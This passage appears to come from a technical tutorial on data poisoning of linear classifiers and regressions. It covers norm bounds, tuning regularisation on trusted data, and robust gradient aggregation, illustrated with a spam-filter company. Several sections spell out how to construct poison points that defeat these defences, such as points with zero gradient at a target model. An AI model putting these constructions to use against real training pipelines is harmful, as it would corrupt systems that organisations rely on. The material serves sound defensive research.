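A very tight norm bound in fact turns logistic regression into a much simpler method. All the slopes are then close to ½, so training comes to rest on the surface of the ball, in the direction of the average of label times features over the whole training set. The poison can shift that average by at most εR, measured per clean example. As long as εR is shorter than E[yx], the attacker can turn the classifier through an angle of at most

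arcsin(εR/‖E[yx]‖)

With 3% poison and R ten times the length of E[yx], the attacker can turn the filter by up to about 17 degrees. That isn't enough to reverse it, but the attacker can change the decision on an email whose features lie within 17 degrees of the clean decision boundary. Changing the decision on one email with features x takes a poison ratio of about |⟨E[yx],x⟩|/(R‖x‖). In the two-word example this gives 0.01 for a rare email, which matches the 10 mislabelled emails that exactly offset the correct ones.

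A related inequality limits the total damage. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) compares the poisoned model with any other linear model h. Training prefers the poisoned model to h on the mixed data, so

error of the poisoned model ≤ clean loss of h + ε·(loss of h on the poison)

For a support vector machine, the hinge loss of h on a point of norm at most R is at most 1 + ‖h‖R. Suppose some h of norm 2 fits all the trusted emails with zero hinge loss. With 3% poison, the error on the trusted emails is then at most 33% if R is 5, and at most 9% if R is 1.

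The guarantee depends on the length of the best comparison model, not on the bound ρ. A company gains most when a short parameter vector already separates its clean data well and no permitted example is very long. If a hard bound is so tight that it excludes every such vector, the company has to use a comparison model with a higher clean loss, and the guarantee may get worse.

### Norm bounds in learning theory

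Learning theorists have studied norm bounds under malicious noise, where an adversary who knows the algorithm supplies a share of the training examples, both features and labels. Shen (2024) analyses a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, with its parameter vector restricted to a ball, in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*. Shen assumes that some parameter vector of length 1 gives every clean example a score of at least γ in the correct direction. The hinge loss is zero only when that score is at least 1, so the ball must have a radius of 1/γ to contain a parameter vector with zero loss on the clean examples.

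Shen points out that the trainer could equally well use a ball of radius 1 and divide every score by γ. A value of ρ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the features.

An earlier analysis that Shen builds on shows that plain hinge-loss training inside this ball is guaranteed to tolerate a share of poison on the order of γ. Every relevant clean example pulls towards the correct boundary with strength at least γ. The attacker can line up all the poison points in one direction so that each pulls with the full length of its feature vector. Once the share of poison is around γ, the combined pull of the poison points can match that of the clean data, and the guarantee no longer holds. The bound on w does not shorten the poison points' feature vectors.

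Shen keeps the norm bound and adds two steps that act on the examples, to obtain a tolerance that does not shrink with γ. The trainer first discards examples with unusually long feature vectors. It then uses a linear program to give each remaining example a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weighted data do not vary too much in any direction. Poison points that all push the model in the same direction create such variation, so the weighting limits their combined influence. Finally, the trainer minimises the weighted hinge loss within the norm bound.

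The proof covers a poison share of at most 1/2³², less than one example in four billion, and assumes that the clean features come from a mixture of at most 64 well-behaved distributions. Shen made little effort to improve the constant. The theorem indicates how tolerance depends on γ, but its guarantee does not extend to a filter whose training data is 3% poison.

Without assumptions about the distribution, the known limits are stricter. Long and Servedio, in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, prove that no algorithm that learns by minimising a convex substitute for the error rate can tolerate a poisoned share of the data larger than on the order of γ, the margin, times the target error rate. For γ = 0.1 and a target error of 1%, that is on the order of one example in 1,000. Shen's theorem avoids this limit because it assumes more about the clean data and covers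 an algorithm that reweights the examples.

### Regression

For least squares, an attacker can still reach every model if a penalty is the only restriction. Liu and Zhu show that when the training set is empty, adding a single example with features a·w and label (B + a²‖w‖²)/a, for any non-zero number a, makes training end exactly at the model w.

In the earlier example of estimating a mean, a penalty of β = 0.05 raises the average that the attacker's 30 measurements must reach from 34.3 to about 36. If the trainer rejects measurements above 10, the penalty raises the required number of poison points from 112 to 118, so most of the protection comes from the limit on the data.

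A hard norm bound is more useful in regression than in classification, because halving the parameters halves a regression's predictions but leaves a classifier's decisions unchanged. If the parameter vector has norm at most ρ and every input has norm at most R, a regression without an intercept cannot predict a value larger than ρR in absolute value, whatever the attacker submits. The attacker can still reach every model within the bound, so it protects the company only if the company can tolerate every prediction between −ρR and ρR.

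## How to choose the regularisation strength when some training data may be poisoned

The threshold formula for a penalised model takes the penalty weight β as given, but the trainer has to choose it, usually by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data. An attacker who poisons the data can therefore influence β as well as w. Researchers have disagreed about how much a penalty protects a model, largely because some of them fixed β before the attack and others let the trainer tune it afterwards.

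### Penalties fixed before the attack

The most pessimistic result comes from *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and Brown, 2018; first presented at a conference in 2015). It covers malware detectors that select features using LASSO (an L1 penalty), ridge regression (an L2 penalty) or the elastic net (both). With less than 5% poison in the training set, Xiao and colleagues could make LASSO's choice of features almost random. All three methods were very vulnerable, though ridge regression slightly less so.

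LASSO is easy to disturb because it uses a sharp cut-off. Under an L1 penalty of weight 0.1, a word's weight stays at exactly zero as long as the average gradient on it is no larger than 0.1. Suppose the 1,000 trusted emails give an unused word an average gradient of 0.09, and each poison email can contribute up to 1. If the other weights don't change, 12 poison emails are enough to make the word's weight nonzero. A word with a clean gradient of 0.02 would take 89. Raising the penalty to 0.2 increases the number needed for the first word from 12 to 138, but other words may then lie just below the new cut-off.

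The attacker has to know which words are close to the cut-off. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) constructs a LASSO problem in which, with high probability, a few poisoned examples can add only one of the unused features to the model. An attacker can find that feature by looking at the data, but will probably fail without seeing them. This proves only that such problems exist, but it gives the spam company a reason to keep its trusted emails secret.

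According to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, tests by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang on a linear support vector machine suggest that a stronger L2 penalty can sometimes make outlier detectors less effective. This may be because the hinge loss of every example approaches 1 as the parameters shrink towards zero, so a detector that looks for unusually high losses has smaller differences to detect. A company that uses such a detector should retest it after each increase in the penalty.

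### An attack that takes tuning into account

*Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020) argues that a fixed penalty makes the attacker look too strong, because a trainer who tunes the regularisation strength β on trustworthy data would choose a different value once the training data was poisoned. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) presents the logistic regression results again. A 2023 study by the same group adds L1 penalties and uses larger training sets.

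In all three papers, the trainer has a small set of trusted examples and keeps them out of training. The trainer wants the β that gives the lowest loss on this trusted set, and the attacker wants the poison that makes the same loss as high as possible:

minimise over β, maximise over the poison: trusted loss at w*

where w* minimises the penalised loss on the clean and poisoned training data

Choosing the regularisation strength when some training data may be poisoned is a bilevel optimisation problem, because neither the attacker nor the defender can evaluate a choice without training the model. The attack by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines was also bilevel, but it kept the regularisation strength fixed.

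Read literally, this formula has the trainer commit to β before the attacker responds, whereas a real trainer receives the poison first and tunes β afterwards. An exact solution could therefore overstate the damage but not understate it. But Carnerero-Cano and colleagues can't solve the problem exactly, so they adjust the poison and β together in small steps. This may end at a local solution, so a stronger attack may exist.

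### Hypergradients

Like the metagradient attack described earlier, this one needs the derivative of the trained model's loss with respect to each poisoned pixel, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call a hypergradient. At the end of training the gradient is zero, so when the poison changes, the parameters have to move until it is zero again. This gives

hypergradient = −Mᵀ·H⁻¹·a

Here a is the gradient of the trusted loss with respect to the parameters, M is the derivative of the training gradient with respect to the poison's features, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Replacing M with the vector w in the same formula gives the hypergradient for β.

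The formula also shows that an L2 penalty makes training more stable, because it adds β to the curvature of the training loss in every direction and the parameters' response to a small push is inversely proportional to that curvature. A penalty of 0.05 cuts the response by about 83% in a direction with curvature 0.01, but by only about 5% in a direction with curvature 1. The penalty therefore has the most effect in directions that the clean data barely constrain, where poison could otherwise move the model furthest.

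For a network, inverting H is too expensive, and the formula requires training to have converged. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead use reverse-mode differentiation through a limited number of training steps, T:

1. Train for T steps and store the parameters after each one.
2. Compute a, the gradient of the trusted loss, at the final parameters.
3. Work backwards through the steps. At each step, use a to add up how the poison and β affected that update, then multiply a by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix and η the learning rate, to carry it one step further back.
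4. Move the poison in the direction that raises the trusted loss and β in the direction that lowers it, and clip both to their permitted ranges.
5. Reset the parameters and repeat.

One backward pass gives the derivatives for every poisoned pixel and every penalty. The attack optimised 350 images at a time, or 274,400 pixel values for MNIST and 1,075,200 for CIFAR-10. Forward-mode differentiation would have required tracking a separate derivative for each pixel value.

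Stopping early makes the hypergradient less accurate. In the example of estimating a mean, with a learning rate of 0.1 and starting from zero, 10 steps give 65% of the derivative at convergence, and 50 steps give more than 99%. In the 2023 experiments, the attacker simulated as many steps as the trainer later used, between 140 and 800, so this error was small. The results apply to models trained for that long, which may not have fully converged.

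### What the experiments found

The 2020 paper illustrates the effect with 32 training points in the plane, 16 in each class, and one poisoned point confined to a box. The poisoned point sharply turned the decision boundary of a logistic regression trained without a penalty, but barely moved it when the model had a strong L2 penalty. The researchers then placed the poisoned point at many positions and tuned the penalty on trusted data each time. The best penalty was largest where the point would have done the most damage to an unpenalised model.

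In their main 2023 experiments, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used pairs of classes from three image sets: the digits 0 and 8 from MNIST, trousers and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, and aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. Each training set had 5,000 images, and each trusted set had 500, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The attacker knew everything, including the trusted set, and replaced up to 1,750 training images (ε ≈ 0.54). To make the poisoned images, the attacker copied real ones, flipped their labels, and then optimised the pixels within their normal range. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

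They present the test errors mainly as graphs. For logistic regression, the pattern was similar under L1 and L2 penalties:

| Penalty | Test error without poison | Test error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Rises steeply |
| Tuned on clean data, then fixed | Low | Rises steeply |
| Very large and fixed | Higher, especially on CIFAR-10 | Rises moderately |
| Tuned on trusted data during the attack | Low | Rises moderately, to about the level of the very large penalty |

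The second row resembles the set-up of Xiao and colleagues and gives the same result. The findings therefore differ mostly because of how the trainer tunes the penalty. A penalty tuned before the data is poisoned is too weak, while one tuned afterwards on trusted data removes much of the damage. But the comparison does not repeat the malware experiments, so nobody knows how much tuning would have reduced the error there.

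This is partly because a very strong penalty turns logistic regression into a comparison of class averages, as a tight norm bound does. Images with pixel values in the normal range can shift those averages only by a limited amount. If the attacker could submit features of any size, tuning β would help much less, because one extreme point can reverse a classifier's decisions whatever the penalty, as in the earlier example.

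The tuned regularisation penalty rose with the share of poisoned training data and then levelled off. Without a penalty, the poison made the parameter vector longer, and the tuned penalty counteracted this.

The penalty weights in these papers, such as 1,000 for the very large L2 penalty on MNIST, are on a different scale from β as defined here. At the learning rate of 0.1 used there, a penalty of 1,000 on the average loss would multiply the parameters by about −99 at every step, and training would diverge. The training code must scale the weight down, probably by dividing it by the number of examples, which would make it 0.2.

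### Do the selected features stay the same?

To measure whether poison changes which features matter, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared the k features with the largest weights before and after the attack. They used Kuncheva's consistency index, which corrects for chance overlap:

(r·d − k²)/(k·(d − k))

where d is the total number of features and r is the number that both selections share. If a spam filter has 1,000 words and 30 of its top 50 survive an attack, the index is 0.58. Two random selections would share 2.5 words on average, which gives an index of zero.

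The index fell as poison increased in every experiment, although the attacker aimed only to raise the error. Regularisation slowed the fall. With a very large penalty, the selected features changed less under L2 than under L1. The penalty tuned on trusted data generally gave an index between those for no penalty and the very large penalty, because the trainer chose it for accuracy and not for stable features. Poisoning could therefore mislead a company that uses the selected words to explain its filter's decisions, even if the filter remains fairly accurate.

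### Deep networks and separate penalties for each layer

The networks in the 2023 study had two hidden layers and between 25,393 and 198,785 parameters. The attacker started from new random weights each time they updated the poison, so that the attack would not depend on one initialisation. The results followed the same pattern as for logistic regression, but regularisation reduced the damage more. The researchers suggest that a network's greater flexibility lets the attacker distort the decision boundary more, so a penalty helps more. They did not test a penalty tuned on clean data for these networks because the search would have taken too much computation.

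In the earlier paper, a network trained on features of dog and fish photographs with almost no regularisation penalty reached a test error of 12% when poison made up 16.6% of its 512 training examples. With tuned penalties, the error rose moderately and stopped rising at about 10% poison.

Tuning a separate penalty for each layer gave almost the same test error as a single penalty, so a company with limited computing power can start with a single one. As the share of poisoned data grew, the separate penalties on the second hidden layer and the output layer rose faster than the one on the first layer, although the first layer's penalty began to rise faster on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 from 20% poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that moderate attacks mostly affect the later layers and that strong attacks affect all of them. The penalties are only indirect evidence of this, because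 the layers differ in size and in how strongly their weights affect the output.

### Regression

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) extended nested attacks to linear regression, including ridge and LASSO, to raise the mean squared error. They chose the penalty by cross-validation on clean data. They also devised an attack that needs much less knowledge. It draws points from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the clean data, pushes their features to the ends of the permitted ranges, and sets the target value to the extreme farthest from the model's prediction. Defences that reject extreme values, such as the researchers' own TRIM, can catch these points. TRIM repeatedly fits a model and keeps the examples with the lowest loss.

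An attacker can avoid these defences by submitting less extreme points. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker two goals, to raise the error and to keep the poisoned points close to a band around the clean regression line, and varied the weight on each. Stealthier points did less damage to an undefended model, so the attacker needed more of them. The tests used up to 45% poison.

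On loan, heart disease, housing and appliance data, most of the defences produced a higher error under the stealthiest attacks than training on all the data did. Some defences also failed against attacks that made no attempt at stealth once the poison exceeded about 15%. For defences that need a rejection rate, the researchers set it at 40% of the data, however much was poisoned, so part of the extra error may come from discarding good examples.

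When the study's researchers tuned a ridge penalty by cross-validation on clean data, the penalty came out so small that it made almost no difference, and they set it to zero for the experiments. The clean data had hundreds or thousands of examples and at most 88 features, so there was little overfitting for a penalty to correct. A regression penalty tuned before an attack may therefore offer no protection. The study does not test a penalty tuned on trusted data after the training data has been poisoned.

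BayesClean is a defence that estimates the regularisation penalty and the noise level from the poisoned data, then rejects points too far from the model's predictions. Poison that conflicts with the clean data raises the noise estimate, which widens the range of values the defence accepts, so it discards fewer good points. In tests, BayesClean outperformed most alternatives when the poisoning rate exceeded 20% to 30%, even against stealthy attacks.

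### A procedure for the spam company

The company can tune its penalty as follows:

1. **Hold out trusted emails.** Of the 1,000 trusted emails, keep 200 for tuning and another 200 for a final check. This leaves 600 for training, so the strangers' 30 emails now give ε = 0.05 instead of 0.03.
2. **Find the normal penalty.** Train on the 600 trusted emails alone with a range of penalties, each several times larger than the last. Record the penalty with the lowest loss on the tuning set.
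3. **Tune again on the mixed data.** Add the strangers' emails and repeat the search on the same tuning set. A grid search is enough for one penalty, and hypergradients are worth the trouble only when there are many.
4. **Compare the two penalties.** A clear rise is a warning sign. To learn how much the penalty varies without an attack, repeat the search with 30 trusted emails in place of the strangers' 30, using different random selections.
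5. **Check accuracy without an attack.** Train on the 600 trusted emails with the penalty from step 3. If accuracy on the final 200 drops noticeably, the penalty is costing the company accuracy that it would have had without poison.
6. **Attack the whole procedure.** Craft test poison against a trainer who will retune, then freeze the poison and repeat the grid search before measuring the damage.

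The company should also compare the filter from step 3 with the one trained only on trusted emails. If the strangers' emails don't improve accuracy, it can leave them out. The image experiments compare penalties with one another, so they don't show whether a model trained on only the 500 trusted images would have done as well.

The company should repeat the search whenever new emails arrive, because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues advise organisations that train on untrusted data to regularly adjust settings such as the regularisation strength.

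### When a rising penalty misses the attack

An L2 penalty can only pull parameters towards zero, so it can't correct for poison that has made them too small. Suppose a trainer estimates a mean from 1,000 clean measurements that average 1, rejects values outside −10 to 10, and tunes the penalty strength β on trusted data that also average 1.

| Poison | Average of all data | Tuned β | Final estimate |
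|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 measurements at 10 | 1.26 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 60 measurements at 10 | 1.51 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 30 measurements at −10 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |

Tuning completely removes the error when the poison raises the average, and the rising penalty reveals the attack. But if the poison lowers the average, the penalty stays at zero and the estimate remains wrong. The company should therefore also watch the loss on its tuning set, which in this example rises in the last row even though β does not.

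The tuned penalty can also rise without an attack. The strangers may label carelessly or receive different kinds of mail than the staff do, and either could make a stronger penalty work better on the trusted emails. The company should inspect the new emails before it accuses anyone of an attack. The size of the rise is a poor measure of the amount of poison, because the tuned penalties levelled off in the experiments as the poison increased.

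### How tuning goes wrong

It is an easy mistake to choose β by cross-validation on poisoned data. The trainer splits the data into parts, trains on all but one and tests on the part left out, so every test part also contains poison. In the table's second row, the test parts would average 1.26, like the training data. The trainer would see no reason to raise β and would accept the poisoned estimate. If the company has no trusted emails, it should label a small set itself before tuning.

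An unrepresentative trusted set leads the trainer to choose the wrong penalty. If the trusted measurements averaged 0.8 instead of 1, the trainer in the second row would choose β = 0.58 and get an estimate of 0.8. For the spam filter, trusted emails that come only from the sales department are of little use for checking how the filter treats invoices, so an attacker could make it worse at handling invoices without affecting the tuning.

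An attacker who knows the trusted set can aim the poison at it, so a larger set may help the attacker as well as the company. In the 2023 tests with logistic regression, enlarging the trusted set made attacks on unpenalised models more damaging on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the poison no longer overfitted a few trusted images. With tuned penalties, a smaller trusted set gave a lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but a higher one on CIFAR-10. These results assume that the attacker sees every trusted image. A company that keeps its set secret denies the attacker this benefit and has less reason to keep the set small.

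The researchers tested only attacks on overall accuracy and left targeted attacks for later work. A targeted attack may hardly change the average loss, so tuning might not lead the company to choose a stronger penalty or help it notice the attack. The company can add to its tuning set the kinds of email it most needs to classify correctly, but this helps only with attacks it has thought of.

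## What robust gradient aggregation blocks in linear models and where it fails

If a least-squares model has few parameters, replacing the average gradient with a robust aggregate can force the attacker to use hundreds of poison points instead of one. The protection weakens as the number of parameters grows, and the poison points that defeat it can look like ordinary data.

### Four replacements for the average

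- **Clipped mean.** Shorten every gradient longer than a limit Δ to length Δ, keep its direction, and then average.
- **Geometric median.** Find the vector whose distances to all the gradients have the smallest sum. (The average minimises the sum of squared distances, which gives distant points much more weight.)
- **Coordinate-wise median.** Take the ordinary median of each entry separately.
- **Trimmed mean.** For each entry separately, drop the k largest and k smallest values and average the rest.

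Suppose a model has two parameters and four clean examples have the gradients (1, 2), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average to (1, 1). An attacker adds one example with the gradient (1000, 1).

| Rule | Result with the poison |
|---|---|
| Average | (200.8, 1) |
| Clipped mean, Δ = 3 | (1.40, 0.80) |
| Geometric median | (1.58, 1) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1, 1) |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | (1.33, 1) |

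If the attacker doubles the 1,000 to 2,000, the first entry of the average also doubles, but the other four results barely change.

### The new condition for reaching a model

A trainer who uses a robust aggregation rule updates the parameters with the rule's output instead of the sum of the gradients, so a target w is reachable when the attacker can make that output zero at w.

For the geometric median, imagine that every gradient pulls the result towards itself with strength 1, however far away it is. A gradient that already coincides with the result can resist a pull from any direction, up to strength 1. The attacker can therefore hold the result at zero by submitting points whose own gradient at w is zero. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves that P poison points can make w a stationary point of linear regression exactly when

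‖sum of the honest gradients, each rescaled to length 1‖ ≤ P

For the clipped mean, the sum of the clipped honest gradients must have norm at most P·Δ, because clipping limits each poison gradient to norm Δ.

The earlier example of estimating a mean shows what this achieves. Suppose the 1,000 clean measurements follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trainer accepts any value. At the target w = 1, about 841 measurements lie below the target and 159 above it. Their unit gradients add up to 682 or 683, so the attacker needs about 683 poison points, which can all be measurements of exactly 1. The two medians are the same when there is only one parameter.

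| Rule | Farthest that 30 poison points can move the estimate | Poison points needed to reach w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | No limit | 1 |
| Clipped mean, Δ = 3 | 0.09 | 331 |
| Clipped mean, Δ = 1 | 0.044 | 610 |
| Median | 0.038 | 683 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 30 | 0.07 | 31 |

In this table, the clipped mean approaches the median as Δ shrinks. *Tracking the Median of Gradients with a Stochastic Proximal Point Method* (2024) likewise interprets training with clipped gradients as estimating the median gradient.

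The trimmed mean fails abruptly once there are more than k poison points. With k = 30, it drops the 30 largest values and so withstands 30 poison points, but a 31st remains after trimming and can be as extreme as the attacker likes. The trainer therefore has to set k to at least the largest number of poison points they expect.

Clipping also makes an L2 penalty more useful in regression. With a penalty alone, least squares had no limit on the length of a reachable w. If the trainer clips the gradients and then adds the penalty's gradient βw, the two can cancel only if

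‖w‖ ≤ Δ/β

since a clipped mean is never longer than Δ. This holds for any data. The geometric median gives no such fixed limit in regression, because the honest gradients themselves grow as w moves away from the true model.

### When sending data is as powerful as sending gradients

Researchers designed most of these rules for distributed learning, to stop participants who send malicious gradients. The equivalence theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows that in personalised federated learning, a defence this strong is also needed against someone who can only submit data.

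With θₙ as user n's personal model and v as the shared model, training minimises

sum over users of [loss of θₙ on user n's data + κ·‖v − θₙ‖²]

where κ sets the strength of the tie. The theorem assumes that every user's loss is convex and that the learning rate is constant. It also assumes, as noted earlier, that users who supply enough data get the personal model they want, whatever the others submit. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression meet this last condition when training adds up the losses of a user's examples instead of averaging them. Neural networks generally don't, because different parameters can compute the same function.

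Suppose an attacker can bring the shared model to a target by sending gradients that settle down to a fixed vector a. The proof turns this into a data attack as follows:

1. Find a personal model whose tie to the shared model produces the gradient a when the shared model is at the target. With the squared distance above, this is the target minus a/(2κ).
2. Draw many examples and label them with that personal model.
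3. Submit them. The system learns the personal model, which then pulls the shared model close to the target.

For example, suppose each user's personal model is a single number, and ten honest users have supplied so much data that theirs stay at 0. The shared model is the mean of all eleven personal models, so an attacker who wants it at 1 needs a personal model of 11. The attacker can get one by submitting data labelled by a model whose value is 11.

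The result carries older impossibility theorems over to data poisoning. No algorithm can guarantee anything useful when half or more of the users are malicious. With fewer malicious users, F out of N, the guarantee can be no better than

distance from the honest average ≤ F/(N − F) × largest disagreement between two honest users

With 10 malicious users among 100, the factor is 1/9. If two honest users' preferred models can be 9 units apart, no algorithm can guarantee a shared model less than 1 unit from the honest average. This is because the learner cannot always distinguish an attacker from an honest minority with unusual preferences.

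If the system ties each personal model θₙ to the shared model v by the squared distance between them, a user with an extreme enough personal model can produce any gradient. If it uses the plain distance κ·‖v − θₙ‖ instead, no user's gradient can be longer than κ, and the shared model becomes the geometric median of the personal models. In the example with ten honest users, the shared model would stay at 0.

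Farhadkhani and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ten honest users with 6,000 images each and one attacker. The attacker wanted a model that labels every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. At each step, the attacker inferred the other users' combined gradient from the last change in the shared model and sent a vector to cancel it. The attack succeeded against the squared distance but failed against the plain distance. The researchers then converted the successful gradient attack into data, and 2,000 poisoned images against 60,000 honest ones (ε ≈ 0.033) were enough to make the model mislabel the digits as intended. Those images had pixel values outside the normal range. A version with normal pixel values worked equally well but needed many more images.

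The theorem does not cover the spam company, which pools all its emails to train one model.

### A limit that no aggregation rule can avoid

*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) does cover the company's case. Its model has n participants, of whom f are fully corrupted, and b of the m examples held by each remaining participant can be poison. Setting n = 1 and f = 0 gives ordinary training on one pool of data.

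Three quantities determine the damage. The variance σ² measures how much the gradients of a participant's honest examples differ from one another, and ζ² measures how much the average gradients of honest participants differ. The constant μ describes how steep the loss is: the squared length of the gradient must be at least 2μ times the excess loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the smallest excess loss any method can guarantee is of the order of

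(f/n)·ζ²/μ + (b/m)·σ²/μ

The lower limit already holds when corrupted participants can only poison their data. Training with the trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of that limit even when they can send arbitrary gradients. A rule built for the stronger attacker is therefore at most a constant factor worse than the best possible rule against the weaker one. When participants' data differ a lot, a few fully corrupted participants do more harm than the same share of poison spread evenly among everyone.

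No rule can do better, as a small example shows. Suppose a trainer receives 1,030 measurements, 1,000 of them equal to 0 and 30 equal to 10, and knows only that 30 are poison. If the tens are poison, the correct mean is 0. If 30 of the zeros are poison, the clean data consist of 970 zeros and 30 tens, and the correct mean is 0.3. The trainer sees the same data in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.15 in one of them.

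With 30 poison examples among 1,030, the proofs show only that the best possible guarantee lies between 0.0075 and 0.19 times σ²/μ. For the measurements with standard deviation 1, the upper figure guarantees that the trimmed mean ends within 0.62 of the correct value, although on bell-shaped data it moves by at most 0.07.

These formulas depend on the number of parameters through σ², which is the variance summed over all of them. If each entry of the gradient has the same variance, σ² doubles when the number of parameters doubles. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) describes the same problem for the geometric median. On bell-shaped data with d coordinates, an attacker who corrupts a given share of the points can move the geometric median by a distance on the order of that share times √d. If 3% of the points are corrupted, 0.03·√d is 0.3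 for 100 coordinates and 3 for 10,000.

### Why the defence weakens as models grow

Hoang proves that in a large enough linear model, an attacker can make any target a stationary point despite robust aggregation. Let H be the number of honest examples, P the number of poison points and D the number of parameters. The theorem covers linear and logistic regression trained with the geometric median or the clipped mean. It assumes that the honest feature vectors are isotropic, meaning that their distribution looks the same in every direction, and that

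- D ≥ 1,024
- H ≥ 6,272·D·ln D
- D ≥ 169·H²/P²

The theorem then states that, for any target model, with probability at least 1 − 2/D over the honest data, some choice of P poison points makes that target a stationary point.

The proof uses the fact that a random vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. In linear and logistic regression, each example's gradient is a multiple of its feature vector, so an honest gradient has only a small component towards the true model. Hoang shows that the honest gradients, rescaled to length 1, have an average no longer than 12/√D. The length of their sum, including random variation, is then at most 13·H/√D. Under the third condition, this is no more than P, as the geometric median requires.

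The attacker can therefore use points with zero gradient at the target. In linear regression, the attacker draws features from the same distribution as the honest ones and labels each point with the target model's prediction. Each such point can offset one unit of the honest gradients' pull on the geometric median, whereas under ordinary averaging it would be useless because a zero gradient cancels nothing. Filters for unusual feature vectors will not find these points, and limits on feature size don't stop them.

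Hoang's argument does not use the honest labels, so cleaner labels do not help. It does require an attacker who can choose features, and it suggests that an attacker who can only flip labels is weaker by a factor of about √D.

Of the four combinations, the result for logistic regression with the clipped mean is wrong as stated, because its proof uses the claim that a single example can produce any gradient, which is false under logistic loss. If Δ is so large that the trainer never clips an honest gradient, the ordinary thresholds still apply, and they rule out some targets. The claim holds when Δ is at most 0.278/‖w‖, since a logistic example can then produce every gradient up to length Δ. The results for linear regression and for the geometric median do not depend on this claim.

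The theorem is consistent with the trimmed-mean guarantee that Farhadkhani and colleagues proved. Their guarantee covers a different aggregation rule, and it also assumes that a single σ² bounds the variance of the honest gradients at every possible model. In linear regression, that variance grows as w moves away from the true model, so no such bound exists unless w is confined.

### How large a model has to be

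At 1% poison, H/P is 100, so the third condition requires about 1.7 million parameters. At that size, the second condition requires about 1.5 × 10¹¹ honest examples and 1.5 billion poison points. Few linear models have anywhere near that much data, although Hoang concludes that linear models of that size trained on web data are highly insecure. At 1,024 parameters, the smallest size the theorem covers, the attacker needs a poisoning ratio of 0.41 and the trainer must have about 45 million honest examples. Hoang also gives a version for models with more parameters relative to the data, which requires P ≥ 728·√(H·ln D). For 1,024 parameters or more, this minimum is smaller than the number of honest examples only when H exceeds 3.6 million.

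These numbers reflect a cautious proof more than the true strength of the attack. For linear regression with bell-shaped features and no noise in the labels, one can estimate the length of the honest sum directly. If H unit vectors point in unrelated directions, the squared length of their sum is about H. The faint common signal adds about H²·2/(πD). The geometric median condition therefore typically holds when

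(P/H)² ≥ 1/H + 2/(πD)

for large D. The table compares the smallest poisoning ratios from this estimate, which is not a proven bound, with those from the theorem.

| Parameters | Estimate, unlimited honest data | Estimate, 10,000 honest examples | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | Not covered |
| 100 | 8.0% | 8.1% | Not covered |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

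For the last two rows, the theorem also assumes at least 580 million and 87 billion honest examples, respectively. By the direct estimate, 1% poison is enough for a model of ordinary size, with 10,000 parameters and about 27,500 honest examples.

More honest data helps only up to a point. The term 1/H shrinks towards zero as H grows, but 2/(πD) remains, so the ratio never falls below about 0.8/√D. With little data, the attacker needs at least √H poison points, however large the model is. For 1,000 honest examples, the minimum is 32, so 30 poison points are slightly too few, while 40 are enough once the model has about 1,060 parameters.

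The spam company can't apply these figures directly because word counts are far from isotropic, with a few common words accounting for much of the variation. Honest gradients then point in more similar directions and cancel less, which favours the defender. The company can check its own case by computing the gradient of every trusted email at the target filter, rescaling each gradient to length 1 and measuring the length of their sum. If the sum is longer than 30, then 30 poison emails cannot hold the filter at that target when it is trained with the geometric median.

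### Whether training ends at the target

Hoang proves that the target is stationary, but not that training reaches it. In linear regression without noise, the true model is also stationary. Every honest gradient is zero there, and since the honest gradients outnumber the poisoned ones, the geometric median is zero too.

The simple attack with randomly drawn features is unlikely to succeed on its own. When the model is partway between the true model and the target, the honest gradients push it towards the true model and the poison pushes it towards the target. The geometric median gives each gradient the same strength, and both groups have equally random directions, so the larger, honest group determines which way the model moves. Given enough data, training moves the model away from the target unless it starts exactly there.

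An attacker who knows that training starts with all parameters at zero can do better by giving every poison point the same short feature vector, in the direction of the target w, and again using the target's prediction as the label. All the poison gradients are then identical, and each step along them moves the parameters along the straight line from zero to w. If the honest directions nearly cancel, the geometric median equals the poison gradient, so the attacker controls every step. The attack fails if that line passes close to the true model, where the honest gradients become very short. This argument applies to linear regression. The identical points would be easy to spot, although the attacker could vary them slightly.

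Hoang notes that the coordinate-wise median behaves differently. If the target differs from the true model in only one parameter and the labels have no noise, every honest gradient has the same sign in that parameter's entry, so the attacker needs as many poison points as honest ones. If the difference is spread evenly over all D parameters, the positive and negative signs of the honest gradients nearly balance in each entry. With plentiful bell-shaped data, about 0.64/√D poison points per honest point are enough, much as for the geometric median.

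### Training on fewer features

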